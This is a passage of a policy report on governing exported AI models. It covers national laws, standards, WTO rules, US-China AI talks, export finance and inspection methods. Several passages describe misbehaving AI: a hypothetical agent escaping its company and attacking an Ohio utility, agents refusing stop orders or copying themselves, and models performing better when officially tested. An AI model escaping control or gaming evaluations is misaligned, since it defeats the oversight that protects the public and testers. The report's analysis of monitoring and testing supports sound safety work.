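The EU's duties depend on where a model is offered, not on the developer's nationality. They apply to an American model on sale in France but not to a French model on sale only in Kenya. Open-weight models are harder to keep outside the law because a file that anyone can download is normally available in the EU too.

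California's law has no such limit. A developer "deploys" a model when it makes it available to a third party, and nothing in SB 53 requires that party to be in California or the United States. The law therefore seems to require the same framework, model report and incident reports from a San Francisco company that sells only to Kenya as from one that sells at home. Courts haven't tested this yet, and they might not let California regulate a developer that has little connection with the state, but many of the leading American developers have their headquarters there.

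New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. If the San Francisco company did all its work in California and served Kenya from a data centre in Nevada, the law would not cover its model. It could cover the model if a small research team in Manhattan helped develop it.

China's rules for generative AI would not cover the Kenyan sale either, because they apply only to services for the public in China. South Korea's Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. It has no exemption for exports, so it probably covers a model built in Seoul for Kenyan hospitals if the model is powerful enough.

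These gaps matter less than they seem to because few large developers sell only abroad. A company that has tested a model for the EU will usually sell the same model in Kenya. But it may switch off a safeguard for Kenyan customers or offer them an older version, and in most of these jurisdictions no official at home would have a clear duty to object. California's rule comes closest to an export rule, but a federal law could override it.

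### Why a certificate for the company doesn't show that the model is safe

Companies that face several laws would like one credential that every government accepts. The closest so far is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It describes a management system for AI in which a company adopts a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems. An independent certifier can inspect the company and issue a certificate. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025.

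The certificate shows that a company manages AI in an orderly way, which matters because a company with no records would struggle to investigate an accident. It does not show how a particular model behaves. Suppose a developer's procedure is to test its prescribing assistant on 1,000 cases and release it if a senior manager accepts the error rate. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 18 cases and the manager approves the release, a certifier could still find that the company followed its procedure properly. A competitor whose assistant made one such error in 1,000 cases would hold the same certificate.

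Wasi and colleagues argue that ISO 27001, an older standard for information security, governs a company's processes, whereas a standard for AI systems must govern what the deployed product does.

California's new auditing laws have a similar limit. They create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 and define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that separate Californian rules could add to fragmentation while international standards were still developing.

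The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers, unless there is evidence that the company doesn't. This is called a "presumption of conformity". The work has run well behind schedule, which was one of the main reasons for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

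The European standards bodies drafted a separate standard for quality management because ISO/IEC 42001 didn't fit the AI Act, though adopting it unchanged could have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks in pursuit of its own objectives, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Developers of frontier models can't rely on these standards yet, so the Code of Practice serves as a substitute for now.

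State laws in California and New York require a large developer's framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If an international body published a sound test of whether a model helps novices make pathogens, these developers would have to address it publicly, though they could probably do so by explaining why they preferred their own test.

### What world trade rules add

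International standards also matter in trade law. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), a government that writes a mandatory technical rule for products must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim such as protecting health or national security. If a rule pursues such an aim and follows the standard, a WTO panel will presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though the complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

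Whether a regulation is based on an international standard can decide a WTO case. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because the EU had not based it on an international food standard that allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".

The agreement also encourages governments to accept each other's tests when they trust the laboratories. If it applied fully to AI, it would push countries towards both harmonisation and mutual recognition.

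The TBT agreement covers goods but not services, so whether it applies depends on how a company delivers the AI. A pump that doses patients using built-in AI is a good, so a safety rule for it falls under the agreement. If the hospital consults the same AI over the internet, it is probably buying a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services would apply. That agreement has weaker rules on technical standards, and many of its obligations bind a country only in the sectors it has agreed to open. If the hospital downloads the AI's weights, it is unclear which agreement applies, because WTO members have never settled whether a digital download is a good, a service or something else.

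The EU notified its draft AI Act under the TBT agreement in 2021, which suggests it thought the agreement might cover at least part of the law. An authoritative ruling on whether it does is unlikely soon, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

A rule that stops a country's own companies from exporting untested goods could conflict with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which generally forbids restrictions on exports of goods but has exceptions for health and national security. A narrow rule against exporting dangerous capabilities would be more likely to qualify for these exceptions than a broad rule about quality.

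Whether a shared safety test counts as an international standard also depends on who writes it. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna, the Appellate Body decided that a standard qualifies only if the body behind it is open to all WTO members. The tuna standard failed because new countries could join that body only by invitation. A test written by the Network's ten members might fail for the same reason. The members could submit it to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose membership is open to national standards bodies everywhere. But ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, and a test of frontier models could be out of date by then.

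## Can the United States and China share a baseline?

American and Chinese developers make nearly all of the most capable models, so a safety test would achieve little if they didn't have to pass it, even if every country had helped to write it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. None of the AI commitments they have published includes a safety test or applies to exports.

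### What a baseline could do without one of them

A baseline that leaves out a large exporter still protects its members' customers from ordinary faults. It protects much less against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose a model from a country that hasn't adopted it.

A baseline without China would mostly delay misuse. Chinese models are roughly seven months behind American ones, so if American developers immediately blocked a new kind of dangerous help, it might still appear in a Chinese open-weight model about seven months later. Software companies could use the delay to fix flaws that the new models can find, but health agencies could do much less in seven months to prepare for a new pathogen.

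A baseline without the United States would leave out the models in which new dangers are likely to appear first. Its members could still regulate American companies that sell in their markets, as the EU does, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration even though the US government did not. A smaller group could also find out which tests work, so that Washington and Beijing would have tests ready to adopt if a serious accident changed their minds.

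### What the two governments agreed in Washington

CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) traces the two countries' talks on AI to a 2023 meeting in San Francisco between President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold government talks on AI.

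Officials discussed AI again during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this the countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting came more than two years earlier.

After the summit each government published its own text. The American one is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The passages on AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both sides, match almost word for word. They contain two commitments:

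- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI
- a communication channel for AI incidents

The two governments' accounts differ slightly. The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and China expected it "in November". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI. A fuller agreement may exist, but neither government appears to have published one.

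China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum would cover military crises in general.

### How the incident channel might work

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company in Hangzhou and starts attacking an electricity supplier in Ohio. American officials can see that the attack comes from China and may suspect the Chinese army. The Chinese government could quickly tell them that the agent belongs to a private company that has lost control of it, and which addresses to block. That might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, provided the Americans believed it. But a government could also send such a message falsely to disguise a real attack.

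The published texts leave most working details open. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel is already running. Kevin Rudd, the global head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it was, but in November American officials still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

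Commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, but a hotline also depends on both sides being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined.

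### What happened in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led American work on the channel, said in a speech on 10 November that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have brought the talks closer to a baseline than anything agreed in September.

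Trump and Xi met on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had discussed super intelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". The headline describes this as an agreement, but Trump added that "we didn't get into the definition", so neither country had a rule to follow.

In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout doesn't mention guardrails. The two sides agreed to write an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump proposed more cooperation in agriculture,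 energy and super intelligence. The White House doesn't appear to have published its own readout. Trump gave his speech against global AI regulation on the same day.

It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place. A Caixin article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as set for that month, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Either government could argue that the presidents' own conversation counted. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

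After he returned, Bessent described a further agreement, giving two versions of it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second would permit much more, since an army could let AI choose targets in a small operation. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

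People can catch serious AI mistakes. CCTV News relays a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. The military was preparing to board the ship when officers checked the intelligence more closely and found the error. But a rule requiring human involvement in the American and Chinese armed forces would not cover the AI the two countries export. American export packages can include defence applications, and a third country that bought one would be free to use it without human involvement.

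The table shows which of these points both governments have put in writing.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In both governments' texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September fact sheet | September statement | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | September fact sheet | September statement | Yes |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Absent from the Shenzhen readout | No |
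| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's NBC interview | Absent from the Shenzhen readout | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | The Shenzhen readout mentions only human control of AI in general | No |

### China's position on global rules

China's government supports international AI governance much more readily than the US government does. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, according to CCTV News' *习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026). In September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's readout, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026).

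China supports safety rules on the condition that they do not restrict other countries' access to technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023, backs a system for testing AI by level of risk but opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. Fu Cong took the same position in his remarks to the Security Council about "digital hegemony", free choice of technology and open-source models.

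A baseline about how exported models behave could satisfy that condition, unless a few rich countries wrote it by themselves or enforced it by withholding chips. China's position also serves its exporters, whose main advantage is cheap open-weight models, but its proposal may still be worth negotiating over.

### What each side suspects

American officials, including Trump, suspect that China would use any limits on American companies to catch up. They also accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). One way to do this is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Suspicion of China makes American officials wary of any safety rule that gives Chinese testers a closer look at American models.

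Chinese officials suspect that American safety proposals are meant to preserve the American lead. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for the two countries to coordinate on slowing AI development. Both governments rejected the idea, and many in China saw it as an attempt to keep the United States ahead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering".

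The Chinese suspicion has some basis. In the essay that set off the argument, Amodei wanted to cooperate with China on safety but also to slow its progress, partly by keeping the chip restrictions. The state-run *Global Times* called this a "Cold War playbook". If both countries halted their progress, the leading country would keep its advantage.

A safety baseline is easier to defend against this charge than a slowdown, because a developer that passes the tests can keep improving its models. But Washington would worry about tests that took months, since they would delay the leading companies most, and Beijing would worry about tests that only rich laboratories could afford.

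### Chips

The Commerce Department announced its new limits on chip exports and rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best one China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while trying to build their own. On 24 November Caixin reported that the United States had also blacklisted several Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed and one linked to Alibaba.

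American export controls on chips make it harder to persuade China to accept a safety agreement. Chinese officials complained about American restrictions at the Geneva talks in 2024, and a government that has just lost access to chips may suspect that a safety test is another way to restrict it. Washington could relax some of the controls in return for testing, but that would weaken a security requirement, and many in Congress would object.

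But restrictions on technology don't rule out a safety agreement. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies banned sales of advanced computers and many other goods to the Soviet bloc, yet Washington and Moscow still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Bessent similarly separated competition from safety, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that competition had nothing to do with whether a human should approve a major military operation.

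### Four rules the two countries could share

The less a rule requires a government to reveal, the easier it should be for these two to accept.

| Possible rule | What each side must reveal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | That something has gone wrong, and enough detail for the other side to respond | Agreed in principle, with no public threshold |
| Ban on help with biological weapons | How it makes its developers comply, and perhaps test results | Amodei has proposed it, but neither government has publicly adopted it |
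| Shared test methods | How it measures dangerous abilities | Bessent expected an exchange of practices |
| Inspection of models | Weights, training records or access to unreleased models | Neither government has offered it |

**Incident alerts** are feasible because each government decides what to send, but that discretion is also a weakness. A government may withhold an incident that embarrasses it, and a company may hide one from its own government. For the alerts to be useful, the two sides would need to agree on a threshold and a deadline for reporting. For example, each could promise to alert the other within 24 hours if an AI agent from its territory gains access to a computer system in the other's territory and the developer can't stop the agent.

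**A ban on AI help with biological weapons** would require little of either government, since both have already renounced such weapons. But promises alone may not be enough. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. A ban on exporting models that help with such weapons would be easier to check, because a foreign government can test a product that is already on sale.

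At present the two countries couldn't check each other's models equally well. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them as long as they like. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models in China, so Chinese testers would need special permission or a third country's help. A fair version of the ban would have to arrange access for Chinese testers, and the American companies would want protection against distillation.

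**Shared test methods** require more trust. A good test of hacking ability can expose techniques a government uses, and a good test on pathogens contains information that nobody should circulate. The two governments could begin with tests for loss of control, such as whether an agent obeys an order to stop or tries to copy itself to another computer. These tests reveal relatively little about weapons, and both governments say they want humans to stay in charge.

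**Inspection of models** isn't feasible for now. It could expose a closed model's weights, which are the product, and the American government already accuses China of stealing capabilities through ordinary access to models. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, 25 years after the two governments opened their hotline. AI is changing too fast for a similar timetable to be very reassuring.

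Analysts disagree about how much to expect. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University also doubted that a formal agreement was possible, but didn't think one was necessary. She thought Trump and Xi only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks as an effort to make stability more durable.

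Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Sacks is probably right about what the presidents could manage in 2026, since they have now acknowledged the danger without defining any rule. But exported models need the kind of pre-release requirements Abiri wants discussed, because an alert comes too late to recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

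Alerts between the United States and China and a narrow ban on AI help with biological weapons look achievable within a year or two, if the alert channel survives its first serious incident. The two countries might also exchange some test methods. A common pass mark is much less likely, because each government would have to let a failing result stop one of its own leading companies.

### Why open-weight models complicate a bargain

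The two countries export AI in different ways, so the same rule can be much harder for one to follow than the other. Suppose they agree that no exported model may give a novice real help in making a pathogen. An American company that sells access to its model can comply by filtering requests, but users can remove the safeguards from a Chinese company's open-weight model.

Negotiators would have to decide whether testers should try to remove a model's safeguards before evaluating it. If testers leave the safeguards in place, both models pass, and the Chinese one becomes dangerous within days of its release. If testers try to remove them, the Chinese company may have to withhold its product while the American company keeps selling. Beijing could fairly complain that this rule bans its style of export, and Washington could fairly reply that no other version would work.

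Developers can narrow the gap by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, so that removing a model's safeguards exposes less dangerous knowledge. The disagreement may also shrink as American companies release more model weights, because a rule that blocked dangerous open-weight releases would then restrict developers in both countries. Bessent said in September that American companies needed to release more weights to counter China.

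As a modest first step, each government could require its developers to give the other side's testers access to a frontier model for, say, 30 days before releasing the weights. Early access would reveal little that the release wouldn't. The test of Kimi K3 in July shows that outsiders can learn something useful even in the last days before a release. But if the testers found that the model could seriously help someone with a pathogen, the developer's own government would still have to stop the release, and neither country has promised to do so.

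## How could a baseline be attached to exports and checked?

A safety baseline needs someone who can reject a system that doesn't meet it. A lender can refuse a loan, a regulator can refuse a certificate, a supplier can withhold goods and a buyer can turn down a contract. Other industries have tried each of them, for power stations, aircraft, nuclear equipment and medicines respectively. These methods work best for products that are expensive and hard to copy, so they suit data centres much better than downloadable models.

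### Conditions on export finance

Many governments have an export credit agency, which lends money to foreign buyers of the country's products or insures the banks that do. In the 1970s rich countries were undercutting one another with cheap loans, so they agreed on limits. The OECD's *Arrangement and sector understandings* calls the resulting 1978 Arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement". Its 11 participants, including the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea, limit the terms they offer on loans of two years or more. World trade rules protect loans that follow the Arrangement from complaints about illegal subsidies, which gives participants a reason to comply.

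In October 2021 the participants also agreed to end financial support for coal-fired power plants that don't capture their emissions. The EU then sought limits on oil and gas, but the talks failed, according to the Council of the EU's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026). In November 2025 the EU and four other participants settled for a joint statement on voluntarily disclosing their energy deals. AI exporters might also find it easier to agree on a narrow ban than on a broad one.

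A second agreement, known as the Common Approaches, comes closer to a safety test. Under the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Common Approaches for Officially Supported Export Credits* (2024), an agency reviews the environmental and social effects of a project before it lends:

1. The agency screens every application. It classifies new projects in which its share is at least 10 million special drawing rights (roughly $14 million), and smaller ones in or near sensitive areas such as wetlands.
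2. It puts each of these projects in category A, B or C, with the most harmful in A.
3. For a category A project, the applicant supplies an impact assessment. The same party should not both carry out and review it.
4. The agency compares the project with international standards, mainly those of the World Bank's private-sector arm.
5. It refuses support or grants it, with conditions if necessary. For category A projects, the public should get at least 30 days to see the main information first.

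The lender makes the decision, and the applicant generally pays for the assessment. If a borrower breaks the conditions, the agency takes whatever action it thinks appropriate under the loan contract, such as withholding the next payment. The recommendation isn't legally binding, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty. An agency may support a project that fails the standards "in exceptional cases", provided it reports its reasons to the other members.

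A review by the OECD (2024) found that 24 countries applied this system fairly consistently between 2017 and 2021, to 150 category A projects and 337 category B projects. These projects made up about two-thirds, by value, of the lending under the Arrangement's main rules. The review shows that agencies followed the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the projects did less harm as a result.

Lenders outside the Arrangement are its main weakness. No country outside the OECD has joined, although China has been invited to meetings. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) estimates that governments provided $98.5 billion in export credit under the Arrangement in 2025 and $24.1 billion outside it, mostly from China. EXIM's *Report to the U.S. Congress on Global Export Credit Competition* also lists $74.6 billion in other official support that the Arrangement doesn't govern, some of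 it from participants. Chinese state-owned companies increasingly finance foreign deals themselves or borrow from state banks, and these totals omit much of that lending. China's two export credit agencies didn't answer EXIM's request for data.

The United States and China tried to close this gap in 2012, when President Obama and then Vice-President Xi Jinping launched talks on export credit rules that would include both countries. The EU and ten other participants suspended the technical negotiations in 2020, partly because the members couldn't agree on how much to disclose about their loans. The Council of the EU reports that the conditions for reviving them at a high level were still not in place in 2025.

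Export credit agencies compete on how little paperwork they require as well as on price. EXIM describes new credit lines in Germany, France and other countries that let one loan cover many purchases, and notes that exporters compare the lighter documentation for these lines with EXIM's own. A safety test would add more paperwork. EXIM's charter also requires it to offer finance "fully competitive" with foreign governments' terms, so its officials might resist a condition that Chinese lenders didn't share. Congress could settle whether to require the test when it decides whether to renew EXIM's authority, which expires on 31 December 2026.

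The Common Approaches would already apply to an agency's long-term loan for a large foreign data centre. The review would cover matters such as noise, water and working conditions, and possibly human rights, but it wouldn't include testing whether a model helps with pathogens. When the World Bank Group revises the standards that the Common Approaches rely on, the members' working party can adopt the new version without reopening the whole agreement. AI exporters could update a safety test in the same way.

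A model may change many times during a ten-year loan, whereas a dam usually stays much as its engineers designed it. An agency can therefore require new tests for as long as it is involved. It has no such influence over a model that people download for free, or over a company that can build abroad with its own money. IAPS calculated in 2025 that EXIM had over $100 billion in unused lending capacity, but that devoting all of it to AI still wouldn't greatly increase the finance available to American companies.

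### Mutual recognition of tests

The United States and Europe rely on each other's safety checks for aircraft under an agreement they signed in 2008. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the lead on a Boeing design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then "validates" it. For an Airbus design they swap roles. Officials told the US Government Accountability Office that this saves both agencies from repeating work that adds nothing to safety (*Aircraft Certification*, 2022). The importing side still has the final say and can look more closely at anything new or unusual.

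The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor at a time, and a false reading could trigger it. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

EASA had approved the design in 2017 after concentrating on the main new features that others had pointed out to it, such as the engines and cockpit displays. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that MCAS "was not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. Review by a second regulator therefore offered little protection against this fault, because it relied largely on the first regulator's and the manufacturer's account of the aircraft.

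After the crashes, EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review and found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have pushed the nose down. When European pilots simulated certain failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also barred the aircraft from one type of precision navigation because simulator tests of sensor failures hadn't gone well enough.

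Trust between EASA and the FAA took years to return. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament in January 2021 that his agency had been reducing its involvement in American projects and had now "stopped this trend", according to Bloomberg's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*. AINonline's *Dickson* (2021) reports that two members of Congress complained about the change. In March 2026, Hepher and Plucinska quoted Ky's successor as saying that the two agencies were working "as trustful partners". A US official has since said he expects Europe to approve two more versions of the MAX at the same time as the FAA or very soon afterwards, Euronext reports.

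Manufacturers pay for most of the tests and for EASA's work, while American taxpayers fund most of the FAA's work. A serious failure can also be very expensive. Regulators grounded every MAX in the world, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion by most estimates. In January 2021 it also agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS.

The FAA accepted Boeing's view that the 737 MAX was a modification of an older 737. The rules for modified aircraft let Boeing judge some inherited parts by older standards and avoid installing a modern central alert system. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to describe a new model as an update. Countries that recognised each other's AI tests would therefore need a common rule on which changes require a new test. They would also need to require developers to tell every country about new abilities.

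The regulators also depend on the companies they regulate. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make many compliance decisions on its behalf, and GAO found that the FAA doesn't usually review the technical basis for those decisions independently. EASA's engineers review the basis for a selection of them. GAO couldn't determine whether either approach produced safer aircraft. A government institute that relied on an AI developer's own test results would also have to choose whether to review them independently.

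Aviation regulators usually spend several years on a new design, and they can ground every copy of it. AI testers have less time because a developer may replace its model within months, and nobody can withdraw every copy of an open-weight model. The two aviation agencies also started with very similar standards, whereas government AI testers can still reach different verdicts on the same model.

### A suppliers' group

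The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year, and the group now has 48 member governments.

The group keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and equipment. Before a member exports anything on it, the buying country must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Since 1992, most buyers have had to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, not only the part that uses the import. The group also lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. If one member refuses to sell such an item to a customer, the others are supposed to consult that member before approving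 essentially the same sale.

AI exporters could copy this last rule. Suppose South Korea refused to finance a data centre because the model failed a safety test. A rival government would have to ask about the refusal before offering its own loan. It could still lend, but it would know why South Korea had refused.

Each government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides on its own export licences, and the group changes its rules only if every member agrees. Exporters pay the cost of getting licences, while the IAEA's member states pay for most inspections. A government that breaks the rules faces complaints from the other members but no fine. In 2008 the group granted India an exemption after the United States pressed for a nuclear trade deal. China later supplied Pakistan with reactors that several members thought the rules prohibited, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the group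 covered them.

The group also can't control suppliers outside it. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold equipment for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It bought from companies in several countries and had parts made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member.

Advanced chips may suit a suppliers' group even better than nuclear equipment does. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A few governments could therefore set conditions for almost everyone buying the best chips.

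A single open-weight model release can supply the whole world, whereas a country that buys one reactor still needs more equipment to build a second. A suppliers' group for models would therefore have to include every country with a capable developer, and one exemption for a favoured partner could defeat its purpose.

### Buyers' rules

A government that buys AI can require a safety test in the contract without permission from the exporter's government. Public bodies in rich countries spend about an eighth of national income on goods and services, so companies take their requirements seriously. Poorer countries have less buying power, but they can pool it.

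Medicines offer a good precedent. Many countries can't test a drug thoroughly themselves, so the World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines and vaccines for them under a scheme called prequalification. Its experts examine the manufacturer's data and inspect the factory. UN agencies and other large donors then use the results when deciding what to buy. Manufacturers pay fees, and donors cover much of the remaining cost. In 2022 an inspection found problems at the Indian factory that made Covaxin, a COVID-19 vaccine, and the WHO suspended supplies through UN agencies. The manufacturer could still sell elsewhere, but it lost access to a major group of buyers until it fixed the problems.

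When countries jointly demand a test, companies can also afford one that a single country's market is too small to support, such as a $300,000 safety test in Swahili. Suppose a company expects to make $200,000 from a contract in Kenya and $100,000 each from contracts in Tanzania and Uganda. If all three countries demanded the test and accepted the same result, the company could pay for it and still make $100,000.

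Competition between exporters gives some importing countries more influence than their size suggests. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin think tank, expects the American export programme to focus much of its effort on large markets where Chinese companies are already strong, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. Its *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) also warns that Washington could use access to restricted technology to make a country buy the whole American package. An importing country can ask for a test when two suppliers want its business, but might not dare to if it depends on a single supplier for chips.

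Writing the test is harder. IAPS reports that Michael Kratsios said the American programme offers complete packages partly because many governments struggle to navigate the US industry's products. A ministry in that position would also struggle to specify a good evaluation. It could rely on a shared scheme like the WHO's, or require results from a foreign testing institute that it trusts.

A buyers' rule covers only what the buyer pays for, so a doctor can still ignore the ministry's tested assistant and use a free chatbot on a phone. The contract for the official product also has to deal with updates. It could require the seller to keep the tested version available until the new one has passed. Sellers can easily promise this for a model, although there is no real equivalent for a vaccine.

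### What inspectors can check

What a tester can learn about an exported system, and who can act as the tester, depends mostly on who controls the computers.

| Export | What outsiders can check | Who can check it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model run by its maker | Behaviour with and without safeguards, and whether customers get the tested version | A government institute or approved laboratory with special access; buyers can test the ordinary product | Weights, internal use and customers' requests, unless the maker opens its records |
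| Open-weight model | The exact file, its abilities, and how easily people can remove its safeguards | Anyone with enough skill and computing power | Who runs it, for what purpose, and how they have altered it |
| Exported data centre | Location and number of chips, power use, customer records and broad patterns of use | The operator, the host government, and foreign or international inspectors whom the host admits | What a customer's model can do, unless someone tests it separately |

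**A model run by its maker** is easy to correct but hard to check without the maker's help. Testers need a version without its usual safeguards to find out what it could do if someone got around them. They also need to know that customers get the same model, because a product can be made to perform better in official tests. Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected such a test, and researchers noticed the difference when they measured some of the cars on the road. AI testers could similarly buy customer accounts under other names, repeat a sample of the test questions, and ask the maker to explain if the answers differed much from the official results.

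**An open-weight model** is the easiest to examine. A tester can compute a "hash" of the file, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one weight. A buyer can use it to confirm in minutes that its copy is the one that passed. Testers in a rival country can examine the same file and publish their own results, so nobody needs to trust the developer's laboratory. But if they find a danger after the release, they can do little except warn people, so the important check has to happen while the developer still has the only copy.

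Data centres are large, use a lot of electricity and are difficult to hide. Belfield proposes that the operators of the largest ones give auditors anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. He also describes the idea of sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with a large training run that its owner hasn't declared. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

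Random checks can catch a large secret training run with a small sample, but small runs are much harder to catch. Suppose 10 percent of the chips in a data centre are secretly training a model and cannot answer a challenge. If an auditor challenges 50 chips at random, the chance of missing the run is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. If only 1 percent of the chips are involved, the chance of missing it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, and the auditor would have to challenge about 460 chips to bring it down to 1 percent.

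The challenges can reveal secret training, but someone would still have to test the models that the data centre runs.

### Auditors and an inspection body

Illinois already requires yearly independent audits of large developers, and California is creating a registry of AI auditors. Belfield proposes a much stricter system, in which a developer would have to show its government that a large training run was acceptably safe before starting it. Regulators could later block the model's release or require more tests and safeguards first. A company that didn't cooperate could not accumulate enough chips for such a run.

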